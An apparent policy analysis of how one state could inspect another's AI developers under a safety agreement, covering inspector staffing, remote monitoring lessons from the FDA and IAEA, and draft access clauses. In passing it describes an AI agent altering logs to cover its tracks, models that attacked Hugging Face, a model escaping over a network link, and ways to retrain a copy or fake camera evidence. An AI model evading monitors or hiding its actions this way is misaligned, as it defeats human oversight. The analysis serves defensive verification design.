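Domestic demand could eventually help B by increasing the number of trained people it can recruit. Vals AI, which tests how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from top PhD programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its contractors. But if B's agreement started in 2027, its inspectorate would be recruiting just as American companies and states were looking for auditors.

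### Ways to enlarge the supply

B's quickest source of experts is its own AI industry. A company could lend the inspectorate engineers for two or three years, and they would already know how large runs work. The American government is considering something similar for its evaluators. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that industry pays such people more and proposed that they serve "tours of duty".

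Secondment would make B's inspectors somewhat less independent. Engineers who expect to return to one of B's developers have a reason to delay their competitor in A, so A would probably insist on a cooling-off period of a year or more before they could return. That would deter many engineers, because their knowledge would go out of date while they waited. B could at least pay them during the wait. If 12 inspectors left each year and B paid each of them $445,000, the top of OpenAI's advertised range, this would cost about $5.3 million a year.

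Technicians could do many of the routine checks. In a few months, B could probably teach someone with ordinary computing experience to fingerprint files, check seals and guard the computer that repeats a training segment. Technicians could then fill both places in each pair, while one expert worked at each developer on weekdays. Under the original assumptions, B would need about 14 experts instead of 36, including the seven specialists.

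The technicians would lack an expert's understanding. They could confirm that the code matched its fingerprint but wouldn't notice that it skipped the safety examples. If something looked odd, they might accept an engineer's explanation because they couldn't judge it. The weekday expert would have to review anything the technicians doubted, and the two states would have to write the criteria so that technicians rarely needed to use judgement.

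B could also share inspectors with friendly states. Experts from other US government agencies already take part in CAISI's evaluations through a joint taskforce (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap that wouldn't be enough for even a minimal version of the center. Lending between countries is harder, since CAISI employs only US citizens. The British institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, though some jobs need a security clearance that normally requires five years of residence.

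Sharing specialists helps most when one country needs them while another has some to spare. It doesn't create new specialists, and the British institute could lose up to a fifth of its technical staff if it lent B 20 people. B would also rely partly on people whose own government might have reasons to be lenient with A, and A could still refuse inspectors of particular nationalities.

AI tools can help each specialist get more done, but halving the specialist work on each model would cut B's total only from 66 to 62, because B needs most of its inspectors just to be present. The tools might do more to improve the technicians, who could ask a model what unfamiliar code does. A technician who can't check the answer would depend on the model's competence instead of their own. If A's developer had made the model, B would lose independence too.

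## Remote audits and monitoring from abroad

If few experts are willing to live in a rival state, B could let some of them work from home. Inspectors in other fields have done this for years, and many more began when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them from travelling. "Remote inspection" can mean three different things:

- In remote document review, the host sends records or lets the inspector search a database.
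- In live virtual witnessing, the inspector watches staff carry out a procedure by video or on a shared screen, and can ask questions as they work.
- In unattended monitoring, sealed instruments record what happens while no inspector is there, and may send the data abroad.

An inspector who reviews documents or watches by video depends on the host, who chooses which records to keep and where to point the camera. The host has much less influence over a sealed instrument, but the instrument can measure only what it was designed to measure.

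### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began assessing factories remotely during the pandemic and has kept the practice. The FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) covers requests for records, video calls, screen sharing and livestreams of work such as weighing ingredients. Drug makers must hand over records when the FDA demands them under its legal powers. They can't refuse an inspection, but they can refuse a livestream or withdraw halfway through, and the FDA won't take enforcement action for that alone.

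The FDA doesn't count a remote assessment of a drug factory as an inspection. If its staff notice a problem remotely and inspectors then visit, the inspectors confirm the problem before adding it to their official list of findings. If video doesn't show enough, the FDA can end the remote assessment and send inspectors instead.

In September 2025, the FDA said remote tools could replace a visit to a factory named in a pending drug application. This doesn't extend to routine surveillance of approved products, follow-up inspections or inspections "for cause", which usually start from a suspicion (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*). A company waiting for approval has a good reason to cooperate that a company under suspicion may lack. B would suspect A from the start, so B's inspections look more like the ones the FDA still does in person.

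Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) also points out that the FDA has to announce remote assessments in advance, and that in May 2025 the agency planned more unannounced visits to foreign factories. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that in-person inspections had largely resumed by March 2022, although the FDA carried out 36% fewer in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it was short of investigators.

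### Ships, factories and auditors

Classification societies, which certify that ships are sound, accept video from the crew for some minor surveys, such as checking a small repair, but surveyors normally still go aboard for major periodic surveys. Buyers of industrial equipment sometimes watch the factory acceptance test, the last test before delivery, by video. They can test the machine again once it arrives, so a misleading video might fool them for only a few weeks. B can't do this later check because it never takes delivery of A's model.

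International rules for auditors also treat remote work as a supplement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024) describes remote methods as a tool not intended to replace on-site auditing. The IAF (2025), a global forum for bodies that accredit certifiers, requires both sides to agree before an auditor uses remote technology. The audit report must then say how much the auditor relied on it and how well it worked.

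That last requirement is worth copying, because leaders in B who read that "inspectors attended the test" should know whether anyone was in the room. During the pandemic, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, relied more on remote inspections but didn't track which ones were remote, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Worksite complaints increased while OSHA inspections fell* (2021). The Labor Department's inspector general considered the remote inspections less thorough.

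### Do remote inspectors find fewer faults?

Remote audits usually seem to find fewer faults than on-site ones. In an OECD survey on food safety, more than 70% of auditors rated remote audits less effective than on-site audits, though over half of the businesses they audited thought the two were equally good. Food Safety News' *OECD analysis sets out pros and cons of remote audits* (2023) also reports that one auditing organisation, Critereon, consistently found fewer faults remotely. Food safety was unlikely to have improved at the time, because staff were absent.

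Health inspections of kitchens in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide a better measurement. From May 2020, county inspectors checked kitchens serving vulnerable people, such as hospital and nursing home kitchens, by video and by appointment, while still visiting most others in person. For five types of violation that inspectors check for in both formats, the video inspections found 53% fewer, relative to earlier levels and to on-site inspections in the same period. The kitchens had time to prepare and the inspectors probably saw less, so the figure combines two effects, both of which B would face.

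Distance seems to matter less for paperwork. *Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* compares remote monitoring of trials at a Beijing hospital in 2020 with on-site monitoring in 2019. The remote monitors found significantly fewer problems with original records, patients' consent, side effects and the drugs being tested. The two methods found problems at similar rates in report forms, but also in biological samples, which don't fit the pattern. The pandemic may also have changed how the trials ran.

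Remote assessment can still catch serious faults. *FDA official discusses benefits, challenges of remote inspections* (Eglovitch, 2022) quotes an official who said it had helped the FDA identify "significantly deficient" manufacturing when staff couldn't visit. A bad remote result is therefore worth acting on, but a clean one deserves less confidence than one from a visit.

None of these comparisons involved a government that was trying to deceive the inspectors.

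### Cameras and seals

The IAEA has the most experience with unattended monitoring between states that are wary of each other. Its cameras take still pictures at intervals, which saves battery life and makes the images easier to review. Software detects movement, and inspectors judge whether it matches what the operator reported, according to the IAEA (2016). Separate instruments measure radiation, which a camera can't detect. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or tampered with equipment.

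Some of these instruments have sent their data to the agency's headquarters since 1998. By 2022, the agency was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. The data helped it monitor sites during the pandemic and Ukrainian nuclear plants during the war.

Remote data hasn't removed the need for inspectors. The IAEA estimated that remote data saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010, a small fraction of the thousands of days its inspectors spend in the field each year. The agency reported that inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, when travel was still difficult.

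### Iran's missing recordings

The IAEA's cameras and seals preserve continuity of knowledge between inspections, but Iran showed how easily a host can break it.

Iran had accepted extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2021 it stopped honouring that commitment but let the cameras keep running, with the recordings under seal in Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hoped to watch them later to fill in what it had missed. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes how this plan failed. In June 2021, an incident at Karaj, a workshop that made centrifuge parts, damaged some of the equipment, and the agency lost data. Inspectors installed new cameras in December, but they couldn't rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

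On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove its extra equipment, and inspectors began taking down 27 cameras the next day. About 40 others stayed in place because Iran's separate safeguards agreement required them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought his inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras came back within three to four weeks. After that, he said in The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, the state of the programme would be "anybody's guess". The agency later reinstalled cameras, but inspectors still couldn't see the old footage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*.

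Suppose a workshop can make 100 centrifuge tubes a week and nobody watches it for ten weeks. When inspectors return, the host declares 600 new tubes, and the inspectors count 600 in the store. The workshop may have made 600, or it may have made 1,000 and sent 400 somewhere else. A new camera will show every tube that leaves from now on, but not any that left during those ten weeks. Inspectors can only look for other evidence, such as purchases of raw material, and that usually leaves some doubt.

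The same gap would be worse at an AI developer. After an outage, B's inspector could fingerprint the approved model and confirm that nobody had changed the file. But an engineer could have retrained a copy during the outage and moved it to another building. Grossi could allow Iran a few weeks, but B could lose its assurance overnight because the retraining might take only ten hours.

B can make such gaps rarer. If each instrument stores its own recordings, a broken connection only delays them. If a camera and a power meter monitor the same machines, either can replace the other when it fails, at least for large jobs. Neither measure helps if A orders all the equipment removed, as Iran did.

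### Opening the same dashboard from abroad

A's engineers work mostly through web pages that an inspector in B could also open, so being abroad would hinder the inspector very little in this part of the work.

The IAF defines a "virtual site" as an online environment in which people can do the work wherever they are. Factories, warehouses and physical testing laboratories don't qualify. Most of what A's engineers do would fit the definition, but the chips are physical equipment. If B treated the whole developer as a virtual site, it would check the instructions but not the machines that are supposed to carry them out.

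Someone has to go into the machine hall to see which machines are connected, for example by following a cable from the server with B's seal to check whether it leads to the cluster running the job. Video would not show that the labels on two identical racks had been swapped. Some electronic seals can report that someone has opened them, but a person still has to attach each one to the right machine, and the instruments need maintenance. The IAEA had to service its equipment in Iran every three months.

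Staff can also speak more privately with an inspector in person. On a video call, the inspector can't tell who is standing behind the laptop, and the call probably runs over A's network. A might bug the building too, but an engineer can still talk to a resident inspector alone in the car park. An inspector who lives nearby can visit at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, while one in B has to ask someone to switch on a camera.

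### Forged video and new ways in

Live video is no longer good evidence that what it shows is really happening. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A state trying to deceive remote inspectors could prepare far more carefully than those fraudsters did.

B's inspector could pick a random number during the call and ask someone to write it on a card and hold it beside the server. This would expose an old recording, but not a staged room or video that A generates live. A sealed camera that signs its pictures would make faking harder, since A couldn't replace the images without stealing the signing key. However, A could still point the camera at a screen showing invented numbers.

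The connection would also worry A, because the Americans used UNSCOM's camera relay stations to eavesdrop on Iraq. The FDA says it generally doesn't intend to record livestreams, which may satisfy a drug company, but A would have to assume that B recorded everything, including any training code that appeared on screen.

A link fast enough for video could also be used to steal a model. Someone who took control of a five-megabit-per-second video stream could send a two-terabyte checkpoint out of the building in about 37 days. At one kilobit per second, which is enough for fingerprints and yes-or-no answers, the same theft would take about 500 years. B should therefore prefer the slow link wherever it can carry enough information, if only because A is more likely to agree to it.

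Equipment that lets data travel only outwards would stop B, or a hacker, from sending commands into the data centre, but it wouldn't stop stolen data from leaving. A model trying to escape could also use the link, so after the attack on Hugging Face, a developer would probably be reluctant to add a permanent link to its training cluster.

### Who should do what

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely first on continuous monitoring and use people as a backup, which makes sense for detecting large undeclared runs. For the agreed safety stage, though, B needs people on site at the hold points, because most of the evidence depends on connections that somebody has to check by hand.

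| Work | Who does it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing connections, fixing and checking seals, taking fingerprints | Technicians living near the site | Needs hands and B's own equipment |
| Reading the developer's training code | Specialists who visit for a few weeks | A won't want the code on screens in B |
| Reviewing the agreed safety data, tests and graded answers | Experts in B | Both states may see this material anyway |
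| Recording power use, data traffic and movement in the machine hall | Sealed instruments | Nobody can watch all night, every night |
| Private interviews and surprise visits | Technicians, with visiting specialists | Hard or impossible to do by video |

Under its 2025 guidance on alternative tools, the FDA already lets a subject expert join an inspection remotely while investigators are at the factory, and it may bring its own equipment for the call. B's technicians could likewise ask an expert back home about a strange test result, as long as the question didn't reveal anything A was entitled to hide.

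This would ease the shortage of experts. If one expert in B covered all four sites during working hours, B would need about nine experts, rather than 14 with one posted to each developer, and none would have to live in A. Four developers with six models each and four hold points per model would produce 96 holds a year, or about two a week, not counting updates. The remote expert would therefore rarely have to handle two holds at once.

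B should still send its remote experts to visit A before they start. In audits of companies' management systems, remote auditors recorded fewer violations than on-site auditors, but the gap was smaller for teams that had made more visits in person. An expert who has visited the machine hall is more likely to notice if the video shows the wrong room.

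## What an access agreement would have to specify

Inspectors can follow a cable across the machine hall or talk to an engineer in the car park only if the host allows it. Unless the host has promised in writing to allow these things, its officials can stop the inspectors without breaking any rule.

### Treaties, protocols and facility agreements

Existing inspection regimes spread their rules over several documents. The top document contains the duties and rights, and the lower ones contain procedures and local details.

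| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and rights | Safeguards agreement | Convention | Treaty |
| General procedures | Subsidiary arrangements | Verification Annex | Protocol |
| Details | Facility attachment for each plant | Facility agreements for many sites | Annexes, with diagrams of the sites |
| Notice of a routine inspection | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material; some without notice | 48 or 120 hours at industrial plants, depending on the chemicals | 32 hours before the team arrives in the country |

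A facility attachment specifies where inspectors measure nuclear material at one plant, which records the operator keeps, and where the cameras and seals go. It is usually confidential. New START's protocol limited an inspection team to ten people, and Wasil and colleagues note that each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. The annexes listed the permitted equipment, including radiation detectors for confirming that objects the host declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

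Under New START, a joint commission could make technical changes to the protocol without amending the treaty. A and B have a particular reason to copy this structure, because training methods change faster than legislatures can ratify treaties. They could put the right of entry in the treaty, notice periods and equipment in a protocol, and the names of rooms and software in a confidential agreement for each site.

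A could sign the treaty and then spend two years negotiating the site agreement. The IAEA's model agreement allows 90 days for the subsidiary arrangements, and the agency can begin applying the main agreement to declared material before those arrangements are finished. B should insist on the same terms. A would also have to pass a law binding its developer, which is not a party to the treaty.

Detailed rules can't keep inspectors in a country that no longer wants them. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

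### Runs, sites and entry

A and B would first argue about what counts as a new model. A's developer could say that ten hours of further training fall far below any threshold. It could also give the work to an institute that isn't registered as an AI developer, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues mention. The duty to declare should therefore cover anything made from a covered model, and A's government should be responsible for the declaration. Engineers start too many small experiments to announce each one in advance, but they can keep a list of them.

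> **Clause 1.** The host declares every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and every model made from one by further training, merging or compression, whoever makes it. The host gives 14 days' notice of each agreed safety stage and records all other training of covered models in a register the same day.

The developer may rent machines from a cloud company or use a data centre in a third country, where A has no power to admit anyone.

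> **Clause 2.** The host allows covered models only on machines at listed sites. This applies equally to rented machines and machines abroad. The host may list a site in another country only after that country has agreed to admit the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues would instead define sites by computing power. Their draft bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A limit this low would stop most secret training, but perhaps not the small job that undoes safety training. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, too little for the two-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier examples but enough for a copy compressed to half the size. They could do 5,000 chip-hours in 13 days. B would want both rules. A will probably ask to exempt military machines, but this would let A run an altered model where nobody could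 check it.

Resident inspectors are already in the building, so they can give far less notice than New START's 32 hours. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, usually requires 24 hours' notice but allows as little as two when inspectors are already at the site. A developer could not retrain a model in two hours but could delete a log. New START addressed this problem by giving the host one hour, after learning which base the inspectors had chosen, to stop moving the weapons they might inspect.

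> **Clause 3.** Inspectors may ask to enter any room at a listed site at any hour, and the host must open it within two hours. Once they ask, nobody may remove equipment from the room or delete records of its machines. For urgent safety or security reasons, the host may postpone entry by up to 24 hours, as long as sealed instruments keep recording and nobody starts new work on a covered model.

### Records, devices and interviews

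After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff chose the first transcripts the investigators saw, and those covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. B's inspectors should therefore do their own searches. Keeping every transcript would take A little storage. The ten million in the earlier example would take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes a token, less than half the size of one checkpoint. "Technical infeasibility", one of the grounds on which OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research, should not excuse A from keeping records it has promised to keep.

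> **Clause 4.** For three years, the host keeps all checkpoints from the agreed stage, and all logs, settings, code and transcripts for covered models. Inspectors search these records themselves, on site. The host may hide a passage that reveals a secret unrelated to the agreed steps, but it may not hide that the record exists.

The two states would also distrust each other's equipment. B could bring three copies of each device and let A choose one for the inspectors to use and take the other two apart. If B had hidden a microphone in one of the three, A would have a two-thirds chance of finding it, and if B had hidden one in each, A would almost certainly find them.

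> **Clause 5.** Inspectors use their own measuring devices. The host selects these at random from identical sets, and they stay on site. Inspectors run analysis software, including AI models, on a computer that both sides guard. Both sides keep its fingerprint.

A would also want to know how B protects any notes it takes home. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, and an automatic process that escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its security controls at one point in time. A might accept similar standards for B's home office. But 12 hours would be too slow for an alarm on a sealed meter, because the retraining job takes ten hours.

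Interviews create a harder conflict, because B wants to speak to staff alone and A will suspect B of recruiting spies. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, since a government might block employees from contacting inspectors. Regular interviews also protect informants, because an engineer who talks to an inspector doesn't stand out from the 19 colleagues interviewed that month. If one of 500 employees knows about a violation, interviewing 20 at random each month gives about a 39% chance of reaching that person within a year.

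> **Clause 6.** Each month inspectors interview 20 randomly chosen employees, and any others they ask for, without officials present. Answering a question about the agreed steps is not a crime. If the host dismisses or prosecutes an employee within two years of their interview, it gives the joint commission its reasons and evidence.

This protection is weak. A's police could still ask an engineer about the conversation, and B might never find out. Rewards would also be hard to arrange. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties resulting from their information. It awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. If B offered an engineer in A that much money, A would treat the offer as espionage.

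### Holds, evidence and redaction

A is unlikely to let a foreign official give orders to its citizens. The inspector doesn't need that power if A's own law forbids staff to pass a hold point without a signed release. A will want a time limit and an assurance that the inspector can't stop anything else.

> **Clause 7.** Nobody may continue past a listed hold point without the inspector's signed release. The inspector must sign or refuse in writing within four hours of gaining access. If the inspector does neither in that time, work may continue, but the host must keep everything needed to repeat the step. Inspectors may not stop any other work.

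If an inspector copies a suspicious log, the inspected party may later claim that the inspector altered it. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by letting the inspected party keep part of each sample. This is easier with digital evidence, because both sides can hold identical copies and compare cryptographic hashes to show that the copies still match.

> **Clause 8.** Inspectors make two copies of any file they may need as evidence. Each side seals one, and both copies stay in a safe on site that neither side can open alone. The inspectors send the file's digital fingerprint home the same day.

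A developer can't reasonably be expected to hand over its training code to explain a failed check, but it could misuse a right to redact secrets from the inspectors' report. Whoever relies on that report needs at least a statement of whether important evidence is missing, like the one in METR's report on four AI companies. They also need a short list of results that the developer can't redact.

> **Clause 9.** Inspectors report the result of each check, its date, the fingerprints and any refusal of access directly to their government, without review by the host. The host may ask for secrets to be removed from the explanation. A reviewer from a third country, acceptable to both states, decides on each request within five days, and the report marks where text has been removed.

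The reviewer would see State A's secrets, so A might veto every candidate. The two states should agree on several reviewers before the first inspection, when neither state knows which of them a redaction will embarrass.

### Immunity, disputes and refusal

The host state could intimidate an inspector by threatening an espionage charge, so the agreement has to protect inspectors from arrest. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have much the same protection from arrest as diplomats. But the host state also wants to search people for disks as they leave the machine hall. Diplomatic protection would normally prevent that search, so the agreement has to permit it explicitly.

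Lawsuits could also complicate inspections. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If foreign inspectors had been working at OpenAI, lawyers on both sides would have wanted their notes.

> **Clause 10.** The host may not arrest inspectors or use its courts to obtain their notes. It may search inspectors when they leave a restricted room. It may expel an inspector if it gives a reason and admits a replacement from the accepted list within 24 hours. The inspecting party pays for damage its devices cause, but not for holds within the time limit.

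Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host sees the preliminary findings within 24 hours of the end of an inspection and can attach comments to the final report. That gives the host a chance to correct an honest mistake. If the two states still disagreed, a joint commission with equal numbers from each would probably deadlock, so someone else would have to settle technical questions. The IAEA's model agreement provides for arbitration, but its Board can demand urgent action from a state without waiting for the arbitrators.

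> **Clause 11.** The host may comment on a finding but not change it. If the states still disagree after five days, three experts from other countries decide the technical question within ten more days. The hold continues until they decide.

B could abuse this by disputing a release it knew was sound, which would delay A's developer by 15 days. The agreement could deter this by limiting B's next disputed hold to two days if the experts decided that B's objection had no technical basis.

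The last clause matters most if A decides to cheat. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors are unable to verify that it hasn't diverted nuclear material, even if nobody has proved a diversion. B needs the same principle, since otherwise A could deny inspectors access and then demand proof of what it did while they were shut out.

> **Clause 12.** If the host prevents a check, inspectors record it as "not verified". The host delays any pending release of that model until the check is complete. If the check is still incomplete after seven days, the host stops using the model. After 30 days, the inspecting party may refuse the same access to the host's inspectors.

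B couldn't force A to switch the model off, but it would have a clear breach to respond to, and it would know when the breach began.

### What published proposals cover

| Proposal | Access it would give | What A and B would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Interviews, code reviews, training records, checks on promised safeguards | Inspectors' powers, disputes, penalties, checks on required tests |
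| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Continuous physical access to chips, challenge inspections, interviews | A check on how developers safety-train permitted models |
| METR, July 2026 | The models involved in an incident, complete transcripts, staff, training data | Access before anything has gone wrong, and a right to enter |
| METR, October 2026 | Private interviews, and code access close to an employee's | Power to hold work, and terms for foreign inspectors |

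Wasil and colleagues come closest to the example, because their inspectors would visit developers to check that they were running authorised code and carrying out tests and safeguards properly. But they explicitly leave several subjects to future work, including an inspection agency's powers, how to handle disputes, and proportionate responses to violations. They also leave open how an international authority could check that a developer had carried out required model evaluations, which is about half of what B wants to know.

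Scher and colleagues go further on sites and chips. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require coalition authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The model in the example, trained with more than 10^25 operations, would be illegal. Their inspectors would therefore mainly look for forbidden training, whereas B's inspectors would check that permitted training included the agreed steps. The council governing the agreement would start with only the United States and China as members, so it could easily deadlock over an accusation that one of them had cheated.

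METR's July proposal for investigating incidents, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would have investigators run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. B would learn more from this about why a model misbehaves than from anything in the draft clauses. But it requires retraining, so A would see it as a way for B to learn A's methods.

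METR's October requests to companies included private interviews with staff, Reuters reported, and ideally access to training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones. These requests are useful models for the clauses on interviews and records. But the companies can withdraw their invitation, and the reported terms contain no penalty for doing so.

### A day's delay

Suppose B's technicians ask to enter the room that holds the approved model. A's officials reply that they must seal the building for 24 hours because hackers have broken into the network. This could be true, and an honest developer might well do the same after a real break-in.

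The draft lets A postpone entry for this long if the sealed instruments keep recording and nobody starts new work on a covered model. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement for challenge inspections. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, but within 12 hours it must start recording every vehicle that leaves. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work against a host that resists.

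A's engineers could retrain a copy of the model in a day, and the original would still match its fingerprint on Wednesday night. The inspectors would have to rely on the instruments for evidence about the copy.

A real security lockdown could make a secret job easier to detect. If A had stopped most jobs, a secret job on 500 chips would stand out on the power meter, since it would draw about half a megawatt at a kilowatt per chip. If A had kept its commercial service running, the same job might be hard to distinguish from the others. B could reasonably accept the first explanation and record the second day as "not verified". In either case, any pending release would wait, because the inspector's four hours begin only when the inspector gets access.

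A single delay proves little, so B should record when delays occur. Suppose A's developer releases six models a year and has three lockdowns, all in weeks when a release is due. If lockdowns happened at random, the chance that all three would fall in release weeks would be (6/52)^3, or about 0.15%. Hackers might prefer to attack in release weeks, but B would still have good grounds to ask the joint commission for evidence of all three attacks.

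### Six missing hours

Suppose the inspectors find no entries in the job register between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. on a Sunday. A says the logging server ran out of disk space. In those six hours, 834 chips could have done the 5,000 chip-hours of work needed to undo the safety training.

A fault, deliberate deletion, or an AI agent altering the log, the kind of cover-up METR warned about, could each explain the six-hour gap. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or roughly 290 an hour. At that rate, the gap could hide more than 1,700 actions.

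The inspectors should seal copies of the logging server's disk before anyone repairs it. Then they can test A's explanation against other records. If it is true, earlier measurements should show the disk filling up, since that normally takes days, and other machines should have recorded errors when they failed to write to it. The power meter should show no more use than the declared jobs would need, and the engineer who fixed the server should be able to describe the repair in a private interview.

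Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks there is a 5% chance that A cheats in a given year, that cheating would always leave a gap like this, and that an honest developer has a 20% chance each year of a fault that leaves one. After finding the gap, B should put the chance of cheating at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%. Suppose the other records then support A's explanation. If a real fault would leave such records 90% of the time and a cheat could fake them 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. This is still above the original 5%, so B should keep the gap in mind but not accuse A of cheating.

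A may need time to find the cause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. B should therefore give little weight to a confident early explanation, and shouldn't treat a later change of story as proof that A lied.

If the states still disagreed after five days, the outside experts could decide whether the records were consistent with a disk failure, but they couldn't rule out that someone had trained a copy. The approved model could stay in service if its fingerprint still matched, while inspectors checked the weights on A's machines more often over the following months. B would learn more from A's refusal of those extra checks than from the missing log.
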